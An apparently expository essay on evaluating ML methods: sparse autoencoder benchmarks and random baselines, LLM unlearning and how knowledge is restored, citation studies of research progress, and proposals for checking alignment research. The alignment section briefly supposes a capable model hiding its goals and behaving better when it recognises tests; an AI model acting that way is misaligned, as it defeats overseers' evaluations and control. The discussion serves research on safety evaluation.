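Researchers designed most of these variants to reconstruct activations more accurately with a given number of active features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, point out that a good score on this trade-off is not enough. An SAE with unlimited features could give every possible list of activations its own feature, which would let it reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature without explaining anything.

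They therefore tested more than 200 SAEs, covering the basic ReLU design and the six variants in the table, on eight metrics. One metric measures the usual trade-off by feeding the reconstruction back into the language model and checking how well it still predicts text. If the model's loss is normally 2, rises to 10 with the activations set to zero, and is 2.4 with the reconstruction, the SAE has recovered 95 percent of the loss. Other metrics test whether a language model can describe when a feature is active, and whether a single feature can detect a known concept such as a person's profession. RAVEL tests edits, for example whether changing some features makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. Two more, SCR and TPP, remove a few features and check whether a classifier loses one concept but keeps the others.

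With fewer than 100 active features, BatchTopK had the best trade-off, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. With 100 to 500, most of the differences nearly disappeared. Matryoshka ranked fifth on the trade-off but did best on five of the eight metrics at typical sparsity levels. On SCR and a measure of feature absorption, it led by 30 to 40 percent.

Feature absorption is a side effect of rewarding sparsity. If an SAE has separate features for "mammal" and "pig", both should be active in a text about pigs. The SAE can save one by letting "pig" stand for both, and "mammal" then means "mammals other than pigs". Matryoshka SAEs discourage this with the loss

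$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ features and $m$ takes several values. If "mammal" is among the first features and "pig" is not, the small group has to reconstruct texts about pigs without "pig", so "mammal" has to be active there too. This extra demand makes the full reconstruction slightly worse, so researchers who looked only at the usual trade-off might have rejected a useful variant.

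With more than 200 active features, Matryoshka was often no better than the others, and its lead on SCR did not appear on a smaller language model.

### Tests of the metrics

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested six SAEBench evaluations and concluded that researchers should not use SCR or TPP to judge SAEs. In one setting, the average TPP score for the same SAE was 0.094, but scores from two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 to show a reliable difference. With 500 features removed, SCR and TPP scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse.

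Chanin also trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of nested groups, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics separated the versions by more than chance, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On nine other metrics, a different version won with each seed. If a paper reports an improvement from a small change to an SAE after one run on these metrics, the improvement may be due to the seed.

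This weakens two of Matryoshka's five wins, those on SCR and TPP. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides some separate support for Matryoshka's advantage. It trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, and Matryoshka recovered the true features best, although its reconstruction was poor. However, about two thirds of the artificial features were arranged in hierarchies, the structure that Matryoshka is designed to handle. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed almost identically.

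The ranking was different on artificial data without hierarchies. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used activations built from 3,200 independent features, some much rarer than others. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered 7 to 9 percent. All four explained about 71 percent of the variation in the activations, so reconstruction quality did not reveal the gap. Which variant finds the most true features seems to depend on how those features are organised, and nobody knows how they are organised in a real language model.

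The choice of variant can also affect whether an SAE finds the same features when retrained. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which two standard SAEs trained on the same data shared as little as 30 percent of their features. When Song, Muhamed and colleagues matched features from separate TopK runs, the average similarity was 0.80, where 1 means identical directions. Stable features are easier to study, though an SAE could also find the same misleading features every time.

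New variants still rely on these metrics. *C$^{2}$R* (2026), which appeared a month after Chanin's audit, adds a term to existing SAEs to reduce absorption and evaluates the result with SAEBench's code.

### Comparisons with random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the usual metrics can tell a trained SAE from one that has learned very little. They built three handicapped versions. One has a decoder whose directions are random and never change. Another has a fixed random encoder. In the third, decoder directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These are the average results over three seeds for BatchTopK on the language model Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 active features:

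| SAE | Variation explained | Concept detection, one feature | Concept detection, five features | RAVEL editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In a separate test of how well a language model could describe the features, the version with the nearly random decoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90.

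Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they write that the baselines match trained SAEs. They compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each metric, and no single baseline matched it on all of them. In their experiments, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on concept detection with one feature, and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons does not show that the methods perform equally well.

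The nearly random decoder can also be less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a new direction chosen by training. That is far above the similarity of about 0.02 that is typical for two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations.

The results still complicate comparisons between variants. If an SAE with a random decoder comes within 3 points of a trained one at detecting concepts, a variant that gains a point or two has not necessarily found better features. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs.

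*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reported an earlier result of this kind, that SAEs often get similar scores on a trained language model and on one with random parameters. In a 2025 forum thread on how seriously to take such findings, commenters blamed the scoring. They argued that even a random model produces features that respond to one particular token, and that these are the easiest to describe. One commenter noted that Anthropic had tried SAEs on a random model in 2023 and could make little sense of the other features.

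That reply explains less of the later result. Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model, and some features of their partly random SAEs responded to abstract subjects, such as future events and deadlines. But a trained model's activations already contain such information, so a partly random SAE may be able to pick it up.

### Google DeepMind's decision

To find out whether SAEs are worth using at all, researchers have to compare them with a different kind of method, because comparing SAE variants with one another cannot show this. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made such a comparison in 2025 and then lowered the priority of its SAE research, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*.

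The task was to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised with tricks that the detector had not seen in training. The simple alternative, a linear probe that classifies requests using a weighted sum of all the activations, was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A classifier based on one SAE feature could not even fit the training examples. One based on about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new tricks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information.

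The team based its decision on more than this task. Other groups had found similar weaknesses. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) matched the apparent successes of SAEs with simple methods. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post on the same research, notes that newer SAE designs had improved reconstruction but warns that this may be a poor guide to performance on useful tasks.

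Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour. SAEs had helped them notice accidental differences between their harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets. They advised researchers to study specific failures instead of pursuing ever better reconstruction, and named Matryoshka as an encouraging example because it seemed to reduce absorption.

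Their experiment used JumpReLU SAEs, so another variant might have done better. But it shows that a family of methods can improve steadily on its own metric and still perform worse than a much simpler method on a task people care about.

### Three families of unlearning methods

Developers may want a model to forget private data or knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. Training a new model without the data is usually too expensive, so unlearning methods adjust the existing one. Most of them minimise

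$$\ell_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{retain}}$$

The first term removes the unwanted knowledge and the second protects everything else. Fan, Wang and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (first posted in 2025 and since revised), sorted twelve methods into three families by their first term:

| Family | What training does | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence-driven | Pushes the model's predictions on the unwanted text away from the original ones | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM |
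| Representation misalignment | Disrupts the activations for that text | RMU, RR, RMU+LAT, TAR |
| Rejection-based | Teaches the model to refuse or say it does not know | ELM, DPO, IDK+AP |

Some of these are variants of preference losses. NPO's forget loss is

$$-\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is DPO without the preferred response, apart from a constant factor. SimNPO removes the reference model from NPO and divides by the length of the response, the same changes SimPO made to DPO. RMU instead trains the model's activations towards a fixed random vector.

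Researchers often use multiple-choice questions to test whether unlearning has removed dangerous knowledge. The model unlearned with NPO answered 28 percent of biosecurity questions correctly and the one unlearned with RMU answered 27 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. When the models had to write their own answers, 2 percent of the NPO model's answers and 16 percent of the RMU model's matched the correct one, compared with 70 percent for the original model.

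NPO seems to have removed more, but it also did more damage. In one example, the model answered by repeating a meaningless string after NPO was applied. NPO also scored 46 percent on a test of general knowledge, against 60 percent for RMU. Fan and colleagues judged RMU the best compromise overall and SimNPO the best of the divergence-driven methods.

Which family held up better also depended on how someone tried to restore the knowledge. Divergence-driven methods generally held up better after retraining on the forgotten material. RMU held up better than NPO on the multiple-choice test after training on unrelated tasks, such as mathematics. Even storing the parameters less precisely to save memory can undo unlearning. This raised NPO's score for supposedly forgotten knowledge from 2 to 30 on a benchmark about books, but had no effect on the biosecurity questions.

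### OpenUnlearning

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, compared eight methods with 27 tuning trials each. Their models had learned facts about invented authors and then had to forget some of them. Because the authors are fictional, the researchers could also train a model that had never seen those facts, and the privacy score measures how closely an unlearned model resembles it. The last column below, a simple average, is not part of their ranking:

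| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.59 |

The harmonic mean is low if any one score is low, so it ranks GradDiff last of the eight methods, while a simple average would rank it second. Dorna and colleagues warn that the choice of ranking scheme can change the order greatly. More forgetting is also not always better. The model that never saw the facts scored only 0.31 on forgetting, so GradDiff, at 0.97, does not behave like a model that simply doesn't know them. SimNPO's lead over RMU is tiny, but its lead over NPO is more convincing because Fan and colleagues found the same order with a different model and task.

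Before comparing the methods, Dorna and colleagues tested 12 metrics and chose the best four for the forgetting score. They trained 30 models that had the knowledge and 30 that did not, and checked how well each metric separated the two groups. Extraction strength, which measures how little of a text a model must be given before it can complete the rest, ranked a model with the knowledge above one without it in 92 percent of pairs. ROUGE, a common measure of word overlap with the right answer, did so in 79 percent.

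Truth ratio separated the groups best, reaching 95 percent, but did poorly in another test. Dorna and colleagues trained the unlearned models and the model that had never seen the forgotten facts on those facts, then compared how much they improved. The model new to the facts typically improved less than half as much as the unlearned ones when measured by truth ratio, but at nearly the same rate when measured by the probability of a paraphrased answer. Only the truth ratio result suggests that the unlearned models had kept some of the knowledge, so it is unclear how much these methods remove, even when the facts are invented.

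## Whether variants slow progress: evidence from 2021 to 2026

Whether a field is making progress depends on what researchers measure, as does whether a new sparse autoencoder is an improvement. Progress can mean better systems, such as models that are more accurate or cheaper to run. It can also mean reliable knowledge of which methods work, or exploring a wider range of ideas.

A field can advance in one way but not in another. Pruning researchers made networks much smaller, but their 81 papers did not show which method was best. If everyone works on one successful design, systems may improve while the breadth of research shrinks. Most evidence that research is slowing concerns breadth, while the best evidence of fast progress in AI concerns systems.

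### Citations in large fields

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects. The paper argues that a flood of papers can slow a field in two ways. Readers who cannot keep up rely on famous papers to make sense of new ones, so authors tie their work to the same famous papers and avoid ideas that do not fit. New ideas also compete with one another for attention, and if they arrive too fast, none spreads through the whole field.

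The citation patterns fit this account. The most-cited 0.1 percent of electrical engineering papers received 1.5 percent of all citations when the field produced about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7 percent when it produced 100,000. The list of the 50 most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next was about 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in those with 100,000.

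Chu and Evans also used a disruption index, which compares later papers that cite a given paper alone with those that also cite its predecessors:

$$D = \frac{n_{\text{alone}} - n_{\text{both}}}{n_{\text{alone}} + n_{\text{both}} + n_{\text{predecessors only}}}$$

The share of papers with a positive score fell from 49 percent at 1,000 papers a year to 13 percent at 100,000. But the index is sensitive to citation habits. Suppose 30 later papers cite a paper without its predecessors, 10 cite both, and 60 cite only the predecessors. The paper's score is 0.2. If reference lists get longer and 15 of the 30 add a predecessor, the score drops to −0.1, although the paper's influence has not changed. *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026) lists five critiques of the index or its use, along with a 2026 review that defends the finding of declining disruption.

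Fields also get older as they grow, and age alone could make their most-cited papers harder to displace. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, tried to separate the effects of age and size. After they controlled for calendar year and fixed differences between subjects, a tenfold increase in papers was associated with a rise of 0.09 in the year-to-year correlation, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The uncorrected figures imply a rise of about 0.25, so age and differences between subjects may account for more than half of the pattern. The same electrical engineers also cited famous papers slightly more often when their field was larger, so newcomers don't explain the whole effect. The cause could still run the other way, with a productive set of central papers attracting more researchers.

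A field can advance while its most-cited papers stay the same. The most-cited paper in molecular biology, which describes a way to measure protein, has held first place every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans accept that few people would call that field stagnant. Adam may be similar. If few of its variants are better, researchers are right to keep citing the original.

The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that attention concentrates in large fields, and weaker evidence that this slows discovery. It also doesn't separate variants from other papers. A field with 100,000 papers on unrelated questions could show the same citation patterns as one with 100,000 small changes to a single method.

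### Keywords, nouns and wording

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, studied 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They extracted ten keywords from each abstract and calculated the keywords' Gini coefficient for each year, which is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly all uses. The coefficient stayed almost flat until 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025.

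Two other changes could produce part of that rise. AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40 to more than 55 percent over the same period, so computer science as a whole could look more concentrated even if AI research stayed just as varied. The Gini coefficient also rises when researchers add rare topics. For example, two keywords with 50 uses each have a coefficient of 0. Adding eight keywords with one use each raises it to 0.73, even though researchers have taken up more topics and abandoned none.

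Lu and colleagues also tracked how ideas appear and disappear, counting a noun as an idea once at least ten papers used it in each of two consecutive years. The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet, the image classifier that started the deep learning boom in 2012, and again after the Transformer, but declined after each jump. The number of nouns in active use also fell below the ceiling predicted by their fitted curve, modestly after AlexNet and more sharply after the Transformer. They interpret this as exhaustion: each breakthrough uses up the variety that the next one needs. But that trend is based on very few breakthroughs, and they consider the data since 2022 too limited for a firm conclusion.

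Keywords and nouns are poor measures of ideas, especially in a field full of variants. A popular optimizer's name can count as a new idea even if the optimizer changes one term in Adam's formula. "Attention" is the same noun whether a model uses a softmax or the delta rule, although the two have different abilities. Many named variants could therefore make a field look more inventive by the count of new nouns and more concentrated by the Gini coefficient. By the noun count, AI had more new ideas and fewer dead ones than the rest of computer science.

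Lu and colleagues found that reviewers' average self-reported confidence fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025, across 73,089 peer reviews. They suggest that reviewers are less experienced or receive papers outside their expertise. Less confident reviewers may catch fewer weak baselines, but the study did not check whether their judgments got worse, and confidence also fell at conferences outside AI.

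In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) compared the text of papers instead of their topics. For each of eight fields and each year from 2015 to 2025, they took 300 papers and looked for similar passages in 3,000 papers from the previous five years. Keeping the earlier collection at 3,000 matters because a growing collection would produce more matches by chance. A language model turned each 160-word passage into a vector. Two passages counted as a match if their vectors were very similar and the passages shared at least six distinctive terms but no run of five identical words.

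The average share of a paper's text that matched recent work rose from 0.43 percent in 2015–2020 to 1.34 percent in 2025. In machine learning it rose by a similar factor, between 2.8 and 3.4 depending on whether Doron-Arad and Mossel removed generic passages about the subject. The share of papers with at least one match also grew, reaching a quarter by 2025. Only about 5 percent of the matched pairs had a detected citation between them.

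Papers with similar wording could still contain better or more original methods. Papers on two very different optimizers may explain Adam in nearly the same way, while two papers that present the same optimizer may describe it differently. The use of language models for writing is a plausible cause of the increase in similar wording, although the increase began in 2021, before ChatGPT. To compare content more directly, Doron-Arad and Mossel had a language model judge which matched passages made essentially the same scientific point. It found 155 such pairs in the six years to 2020 and 139 in 2025 alone. This is better evidence of repetition than similar wording is, but a paper can repeat a familiar point and still make a new contribution.

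### Falling prices and losses

Systems have meanwhile improved very fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, a newer model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

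How fast prices fell depends on which price is measured. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a quality-adjusted index of the posted prices of 3,208 models and found that it roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest price for reaching a fixed score, which naturally falls faster than prices across a whole market. In their figures, the decline slows from 75-fold a year when a score is new to 4.7-fold two years later, perhaps because developers can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

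A second sign of fast progress comes from pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 predict a fixed set of the company's own code. Using these data, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026) calculated that the models' loss on this code fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and 14 percent a year in the second.

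There is little agreement on what the jump means. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the test set is small and that the figures may not correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens, but doubts that the jump is an artefact. The slow earlier trend may also understate progress, since pretraining loss, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on three of four broader measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two capability indices do not show the break seen in OpenAI's loss.

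### How much came from published variants

We can't tell from the prices or the losses which research produced the improvement. Roodman and Bye report that AI got cheaper about six times as fast as computing power did, so cheaper chips can explain only a small part of the fall in prices. The rest could come from better algorithms, better data, smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, or lower profit margins. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI's loss dropped because the company solved its problems with scaling up pretraining, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then drew on unused computing power. That explanation would be consistent with the public record, but it leaves open how much of the research was new and where it came from.

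Some published variants clearly contributed. Muon was one of many competing optimizers, and developers now use it to train very large models. But its measured speedup over a tuned AdamW was 1.1 to 1.3 times, and a 13-fold fall in the price of using a model would take about ten independent 1.3-fold gains every year. Muon also reduces the cost of training, which affects that price only indirectly.

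Academic papers may miss some of the changes that matter most. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes methods that help little, or even hurt, in small training runs but become valuable in large ones. In his made-up example, a mixture-of-experts design makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient, but it makes runs with 100,000 times as much computation 4 times as efficient. If many important methods are like this, a large company could find them while academic groups with small models correctly report no gain.

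Fast progress also doesn't rule out that variants slow it down. A field that improves 13-fold a year might improve 20-fold if its researchers spent their time differently. Total progress can speed up while each researcher achieves less. If a field doubles its workforce and its systems improve 20 percent faster, progress per researcher has fallen by 40 percent. The figures on prices and losses show that AI systems have kept improving, which few critics of variants dispute.

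### The case for searching in parallel

Philosophers of science have long argued that a community should not put everyone on the most promising method. Philip Kitcher set out the argument in 1990. Suppose ten researchers can work on method A or method B. With $n$ people, A succeeds with probability $0.6\,(1 - 0.5^n)$ and B with probability $0.3\,(1 - 0.5^n)$, so A is more likely to succeed when both have the same number of people. If all ten work on A, the chance of success is 60 percent. Moving four of them to B lowers A's chance by less than one percentage point and raises the chance that at least one method succeeds to 71 percent, assuming the two succeed or fail independently.

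Kitcher also showed that researchers who only want credit can end up near this division. If the members of a successful team are equally likely to win the prize, each of ten people working on A has a 6 percent chance of winning it, while someone who moves to B alone has a 15 percent chance. People keep moving until seven work on A and three on B, which gives the community a 70 percent chance of success. Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that science's priority rule, which gives credit only to the first discoverer, helps produce a good division of labour. The rule suits problems where a second discovery is of no further use.

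These arguments support variety only if the methods can fail for different reasons. Twenty variants of Adam that all try to correct the same weakness are more like twenty people working on method A. New names also weaken the priority rule when a small change and a new acronym make a rediscovery look like a first discovery, because its author can still get credit for it.

Kevin Zollman's work from 2007 to 2010 adds a reason to keep weaker-looking methods alive for a while. In his simulations, scientists who don't know which of two methods is better each try the one they favour and share the results with some colleagues. If everyone sees every result, a few unlucky early trials can make the whole community abandon the better method, and nobody then produces the data that would correct the mistake. Groups that share results with fewer colleagues learn more slowly but more often settle on the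 better method. Zollman's historical example is the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers, which most researchers dropped after a large study in 1954 failed to find the bacteria. Two Australian doctors revived the theory in the 1980s and turned out to be right.

Neural networks had a similar history, since AI researchers largely gave up on them for long periods before 2012. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) later found in simulations that sharing less helps only when the problem is hard, meaning there are few researchers, little data and small differences between the methods. Research on variants commonly involves small differences and few runs, but not few researchers. In Zollman's account, variety also has to end once there is enough evidence. When dozens of variants survive because nobody compares them, researchers don't learn which ones work better.

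### How to spend 200 training runs

A simple model shows how trying more variants trades off against testing each one properly. Suppose a field can afford 200 training runs. The variants' true gains over the baseline average zero, with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 0.5 points. Each run adds seed noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2 points. The field tests $N$ variants with $n$ runs each and adopts the one with the highest average score. If the gains and the noise are normally distributed and independent, the expected true gain of the winner is

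$$e_N\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}}$$

where $e_N$ is the expected highest value among $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 2.75 for 200 draws and 1.87 for 20.

| Variants | Runs each | Apparent gain of the winner | True gain of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 5.7 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 5 | 2.2 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.7 | 0.49 |

When 200 variants are tested once each, the winner appears to be 5.7 points better than the baseline, but its true advantage averages only 0.33 points, and about one time in four it is worse than the baseline. Testing 20 variants ten times each uses the same computation and raises the average gain to 0.58 points. Testing only five variants gains less than testing 20, because the best of five is unlikely to be very good.

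The result reverses if noise is low or true gains vary widely. With the same spread of true gains, testing 200 variants once each does better than testing 20 variants ten times each when the noise is below about 0.6 points. At the original noise level, it does better when true gains vary by more than about 1.6 points.

Rare breakthroughs can also make it better to test many variants quickly than a few carefully. Suppose one variant in 200 improves results by 10 points and the rest have no effect. A sample of 200 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one that helps, and a gain that large usually stands out even in a single run, so the expected gain is about 6 points. A sample of 20 has less than a 10 percent chance, for an expected gain of about 1 point. Many quick experiments therefore make sense for researchers who expect the next Transformer to come from an unlikely idea, but not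 for those who expect only another slight improvement on Adam.

The field can also do both by running 100 variants once and then giving the ten best another ten runs each. Under the original assumptions, the expected gain is about 0.67 points, which is higher than in any row of the table. Papers with a single noisy comparison could serve as the first round, but only if someone then retests the best methods together. In metric learning, that retest didn't happen until 2020, 14 years after the contrastive loss was introduced.

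The model leaves out the work of inventing and coding each variant, and including it would favour trying fewer. It also assumes that every method is tuned equally and that the field identifies and adopts a winner. When each paper compares its own variant with its own baseline, the field may not gain even the 0.33 points.

### A study that could isolate the effect

No known study isolates the effect of method variants on progress. Researchers could label the variants in a random sample of papers from many subfields, then compare progress in subfields of similar age and size but different shares of variants. Even a clear correlation would be hard to interpret, because people may turn to small changes when a subfield has run out of better ideas, in which case slow progress would be causing the variants.

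An experiment could separate these explanations. Conferences could jointly assign subfields at random to three groups for several years. The first would keep its current rules. The second would require every new method to be tested on a shared benchmark with equal tuning, but researchers could still publish variants as separate papers. The third would use the same benchmark, but researchers would get credit for variants in a joint report instead of separate papers. Comparing the second and third groups would show the effect of separate papers, apart from the effect of better testing.

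At the end of the experiment, independent teams would measure all three kinds of progress. For systems, they would test the best method from each subfield on new tasks against the best one from before the experiment. For reliable knowledge, they would check how many of the claimed gains recur with new seeds. For breadth, experts who do not know which rule applied would count the different mechanisms researchers had tried, because these cannot be counted by keyword.

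Such an experiment would have to be very large. By a common rule of thumb, an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference $\Delta$ requires $16\,(s/\Delta)^2$ subfields per group, where $s$ is the standard deviation between subfields. If subfields typically improve by 10 points with a standard deviation of 10, detecting a difference of 5 points takes 64 subfields per group, or 192 across three groups. Matching subfields by their earlier rate of progress could reduce that number. Authors could avoid the rules by submitting elsewhere, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

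## How alignment research could be organized and evaluated

An experiment on 192 subfields would take years, and people who fund, review or do alignment research must make choices now. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend and to prevent serious harm from them. Several proposals for dealing with near-identical methods come from the wider field of machine learning, and whether they suit alignment depends on how much its problems differ from those of the wider field.

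### How alignment differs

Alignment researchers often rely on proxy measures of their goal, as the developers of sparse autoencoders do, but how often depends on what they mean by alignment. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three meanings in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. An aligned system may be one that reliably does what people ask, does not make harmful social trends worse, or will not work against people in pursuit of other goals. Under the first meaning, a preference loss that improves instruction following is progress in alignment, and ordinary tests measure it fairly directly. Under the third, no test of a current model is conclusive, because the fear is that a more capable model will hide its goals until nobody can stop it. The meanings can also conflict. Training a model to make fewer false statements makes it more reliable but also more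 competent, which is dangerous if its goals are harmful.

Other fields use proxies too, but alignment proxies are harder to check because nobody can look directly at a model's goals. In image generation, FID is a proxy for image quality, and anyone can look at the images and notice when the score is misleading.

Failures may also be rare or hidden. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that most AI research shows what a system can do on average, while alignment research has to show what it will not do in the worst case. That takes many more tests. If a model passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its true failure rate is about $3/n$. So 300 clean tests show only that the model fails less than about 1 percent of the time, and ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean tests.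 If the model recognizes tests and behaves better during them, even 300,000 clean tests are weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

Published alignment work fits this description only in part. In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found that only four reported worst-case or adversarial results. Many of the failures researchers study, such as flattering users or obeying a disguised harmful request, are also common enough to count with an ordinary benchmark.

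Finally, relying on a safeguard that does not work can do more harm than rejecting one that works. If the first mistake does harm $L$ and the second does harm $G$, people should rely on a safeguard only if the probability that it works exceeds $L/(L+G)$. That threshold is 50 percent when the harms are equal and 98 percent when the first is 50 times as large. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from privacy research. A paper that won an award in 2022 claimed that a technique called dataset condensation could train private models. Carlini and colleagues then found it no more private than a naive baseline, so anyone who had trusted it could have exposed personal data. But a preference loss that raises scores on mathematics problems gives no assurance of safety, so its inventors need no stricter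 evidence than the inventors of an optimizer.

### Shared code and several scales

The remedies from other subfields apply directly to such ordinary methods. Researchers can put competing methods in one codebase, give each the same tuning budget, publish how much scores vary by chance, and repeat the comparison at several model sizes. This would expose the weak baselines, lucky seeds and gains that depend on model size that have misled researchers elsewhere. However, someone has to maintain the code, usually for little credit, and the runs are expensive, since adding two larger model sizes more than triples the bill.

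A standard benchmark can also narrow a field, because researchers work on whatever it measures and a method that solves a different problem looks like a failure. Matryoshka autoencoders, for example, would have lost a comparison based only on reconstruction. Using several different kinds of tests and keeping at least one secret reduces this risk, but reviewers would still have to accept some work that the benchmark cannot score.

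### Credit for corrections

Better tests help little if researchers gain nothing from reporting the results. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a researcher who discovered that a new optimizer had beaten a badly tuned baseline, but described this only on Twitter because they thought the community would not value a paper about it. Another critique appeared in a peer-reviewed online journal but received 2 percent as many citations as the paper it criticized. Most large machine learning conferences have no editors who can remove a flawed paper or attach a correction.

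Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences such as NeurIPS to open a peer-reviewed track for refutations and critiques, and to link each one to the paper it addresses. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous, substantive, constructive and significant, and the original authors could respond.

They would also reject critiques that only correct the attribution of an idea. This could exclude some corrections that matter for near-identical methods. One of their examples is an award-winning 2023 paper on optimization whose core contribution, according to Orabona, was already eight years old. A critic who proves that a new method equals an old one might also have to show that this changes which method people should use.

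Refutations can be wrong too. Researchers who criticized a defence against adversarial images (images altered to fool a classifier) later found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. A track that rewards refutations could also reward false ones that arise by chance, since a critic who repeats a comparison with three random seeds will often miss a real gain and can then report that it failed to replicate. The track would need to require a minimum statistical power for negative results. It would also need qualified reviewers, and Schaeffer and colleagues themselves complain that NeurIPS, which received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, does not have enough of them.

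### Replication by other teams

Navaie would go further and make independent verification a norm, with several teams trying to break each safety claim. None of the ten papers in the pilot cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is so small that the true share could be as high as 28 percent. Most papers also appear before anyone has had time to replicate them, so checking the same papers two years later would be more informative.

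The main drawback is that a second team has to repeat the work. That team may also need access to a private model or attack methods that are dangerous to publish. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure for such cases. A harder problem is that groups that wait for verification will publish later than their rivals, so few will be the first to wait unless conferences or funders require it. Replication also does not fully prevent careless research. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, careless labs took over even when half of all studies were replications.

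Requiring adversarial replication of every paper would probably waste effort. Navaie also argues that a safety claim should have stronger evidence when its failure would be more severe. By that principle, a safeguard that people will rely on needs a second team trying to break it, but a loss function that improves mathematics scores does not.

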